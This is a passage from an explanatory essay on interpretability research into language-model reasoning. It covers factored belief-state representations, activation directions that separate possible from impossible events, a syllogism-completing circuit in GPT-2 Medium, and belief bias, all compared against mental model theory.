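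In one sense, a belief state holds several possibilities at once, because several hidden states have a probability above zero. New evidence eliminates some of them, as searching the kitchen eliminates one place for the keys. Each extra state adds only one number to a belief state, whereas people tend to start with one mental model and make more errors when they need several. But unlike a mental model, whose parts correspond to parts of the situation, a hidden state in these experiments is only a label.

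The finding could also fit the rule account. The update above is a rule that works whatever the states stand for, though it operates on probabilities rather than the form of sentences. Any system that predicted these sequences perfectly would need the same information in some form, so its presence alone does little to distinguish the two accounts. The geometry is more informative, because a list of formulas doesn't require similar beliefs to have similar representations.

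For reasoning, it matters more whether a network tracks whole possibilities or their separate parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on text produced by five hidden processes running in parallel, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations.

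Using fewer dimensions in this way doesn't make predictions worse when the processes are independent. When the researchers added noise that made beliefs about the processes depend on one another, the networks still used about 10 dimensions early in training. They added more only gradually, as training penalized the less accurate predictions that came from using so few.

Separate tracking loses the exclusion in an exclusive "or". If a box contains a blue marble or a brown one, but not both, a system with separate entries for "blue, 50%" and "brown, 50%" does not record that the two exclude each other. Separate tracking would also merge the possibilities that Ann is in Bath and that Ben is in Ayr, as the model theory predicts people will. It would not put Ann in two places, because her location is a single entry.

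The parallel is only suggestive, since these were small networks trained on artificial sequences. Larger language models handle exclusive "or" too well to rely only on separate entries. A direct test would examine the larger models' activations after the chains of "or" described in the section on working memory. If a network represented each possibility separately, the inclusive chains should take up many more dimensions than the exclusive ones.

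### What can happen and what cannot

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether networks represent possibility itself. They used four kinds of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences, subtracted the network's activations for one category from those for the other, and averaged the differences. This gave a direction in the network's activations along which they could place any new sentence.

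In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences as well as or better than the probabilities the model gave them, sometimes by a wide margin. They worked even for pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "the teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher". They also matched human judgments more closely than the probabilities did. The table gives some of the researchers' examples, with estimates from Google's Gemma-2-9B.

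| Someone is about to... | People who called it possible | Estimate from directions | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

People also treat possibility as more than a matter of likelihood. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), they rated impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely but could still tell them apart. The language models first learned to separate inconceivable events from the rest, and only later improbable events from impossible ones. The evidence that the models use these directions is weaker, because Lepori and colleagues describe their experiments on steering the models' text as preliminary.

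These directions concern what can happen in the world, whereas the model theory is mainly about what is possible given the premises. Once someone has searched the kitchen and not found the keys, "the keys are in the kitchen" describes an ordinary event but is no longer a possibility. An experimenter could check whether the search moves that sentence along the direction from probable to impossible. If it didn't, the directions might still help with modulation, since a system needs such knowledge to rule out a flute that isn't an instrument. But a system of formal rules could also use that knowledge, as extra premises.

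### A circuit for syllogisms

The most detailed evidence for rule-like processing comes from GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the circuit, or set of components, that completes syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They measured how strongly the model favored the correct answer, C, over B.

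To find the components, they replaced the second B with a new letter, so that the premises no longer connected. They then patched activations from the original run into the altered one, piece by piece, to see which pieces restored the preference for C. Most of the important ones were attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. The process has four stages:

1. Early heads repeat the first premise, "all A are B", which favors the wrong answer, B.
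2. Other heads detect that B has appeared twice.
3. A head in the middle of the network uses this to make B less likely.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the text, and it becomes the answer.

The circuit alone did as well as the whole network when the researchers ablated the other heads, and performance fell when they ablated the circuit. The circuit also worked with numbers instead of letters and with "each... is" instead of "all... are". One would expect this insensitivity to content from a formal rule, and nothing in the circuit looks like a model of individuals who are A, B and C.

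But the circuit corrects an early mistake by avoiding the repeated term, not by applying the rule that connects the two premises. A procedure that did only this could also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which doesn't follow. The researchers tested only valid forms, so they did not find out whether the circuit makes this mistake.

The origin of the syllogism circuit may have little to do with logic. *Position* (2025) argues that the valid conclusions language models reach without further training can be by-products of mechanisms for producing plausible text. One example is the circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". Like the syllogism circuit, this one detects a repeated word, suppresses it and copies the other candidate. A network that learned to do this with names could get some syllogisms right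 without learning anything about "all".

The results for other forms of syllogism fit this suspicion. Kim and colleagues tested all 15 forms that are valid even if there are no As, Bs or Cs. The table shows four of them. The test compared only two candidate answers, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Syllogism | Correct | Is the circuit necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
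| All B are C; some B are A; so some A are C | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| No B are C; all A are B; so no A are C | 59% | Yes | No |
| All C are B; no A are B; so no A are C | 4% | No | No |

The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four syllogism forms that GPT-2 Medium got right at least 60% of the time, none of which contained a negative. On some of the other forms, the network gave the wrong term a much higher probability than the right one, which would not happen if it applied a general rule for syllogisms. Similar circuits appeared in other small models, including Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, while Qwen 2.5 suppressed the repeated term at a different point in the text.

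World knowledge also interferes. When real words replaced the letters, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans", and not when they were false, as in "All people are blond". Changing the first term should not affect the choice between the other two, and with letters it had almost no effect on average. With real words, it substantially weakened the preference for the correct answer, though the effect varied a lot between examples. The researchers attribute this to additional heads that carry knowledge from training.

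This resembles belief bias in people, and it persists in later systems. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found significant belief bias in most of the language models it tested. Studdiford and Lupyan's experiments on the internals of language models also support pattern matching. Mental model theory also predicts that content affects reasoning when mental models include knowledge, but here the knowledge seems to compete with a word-based procedure instead of helping to build a representation of the people described.

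### How far the methods reach

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applies these methods to written deductions. It treats a chain of thought as a graph of steps from facts and rules to a conclusion, divides each step into parts, such as choosing a premise, and uses interventions to look for the circuits behind each part. This could show how a network gets from one written line to the next. But the prompts contain worked examples in a fixed format, so the circuits might reflect how the model follows those examples rather than how it would reason without them.

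No one has yet produced a comparable account of the most capable systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most detailed circuits come from small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and that explaining a behavior of GPT-2 is far from explaining reasoning in a leading model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning models, concludes that the field has not yet moved from description to systematic understanding.

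Neel Nanda, who led the second Othello study, has since shifted his team to problems whose solutions it can test on current models. He explained why in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.
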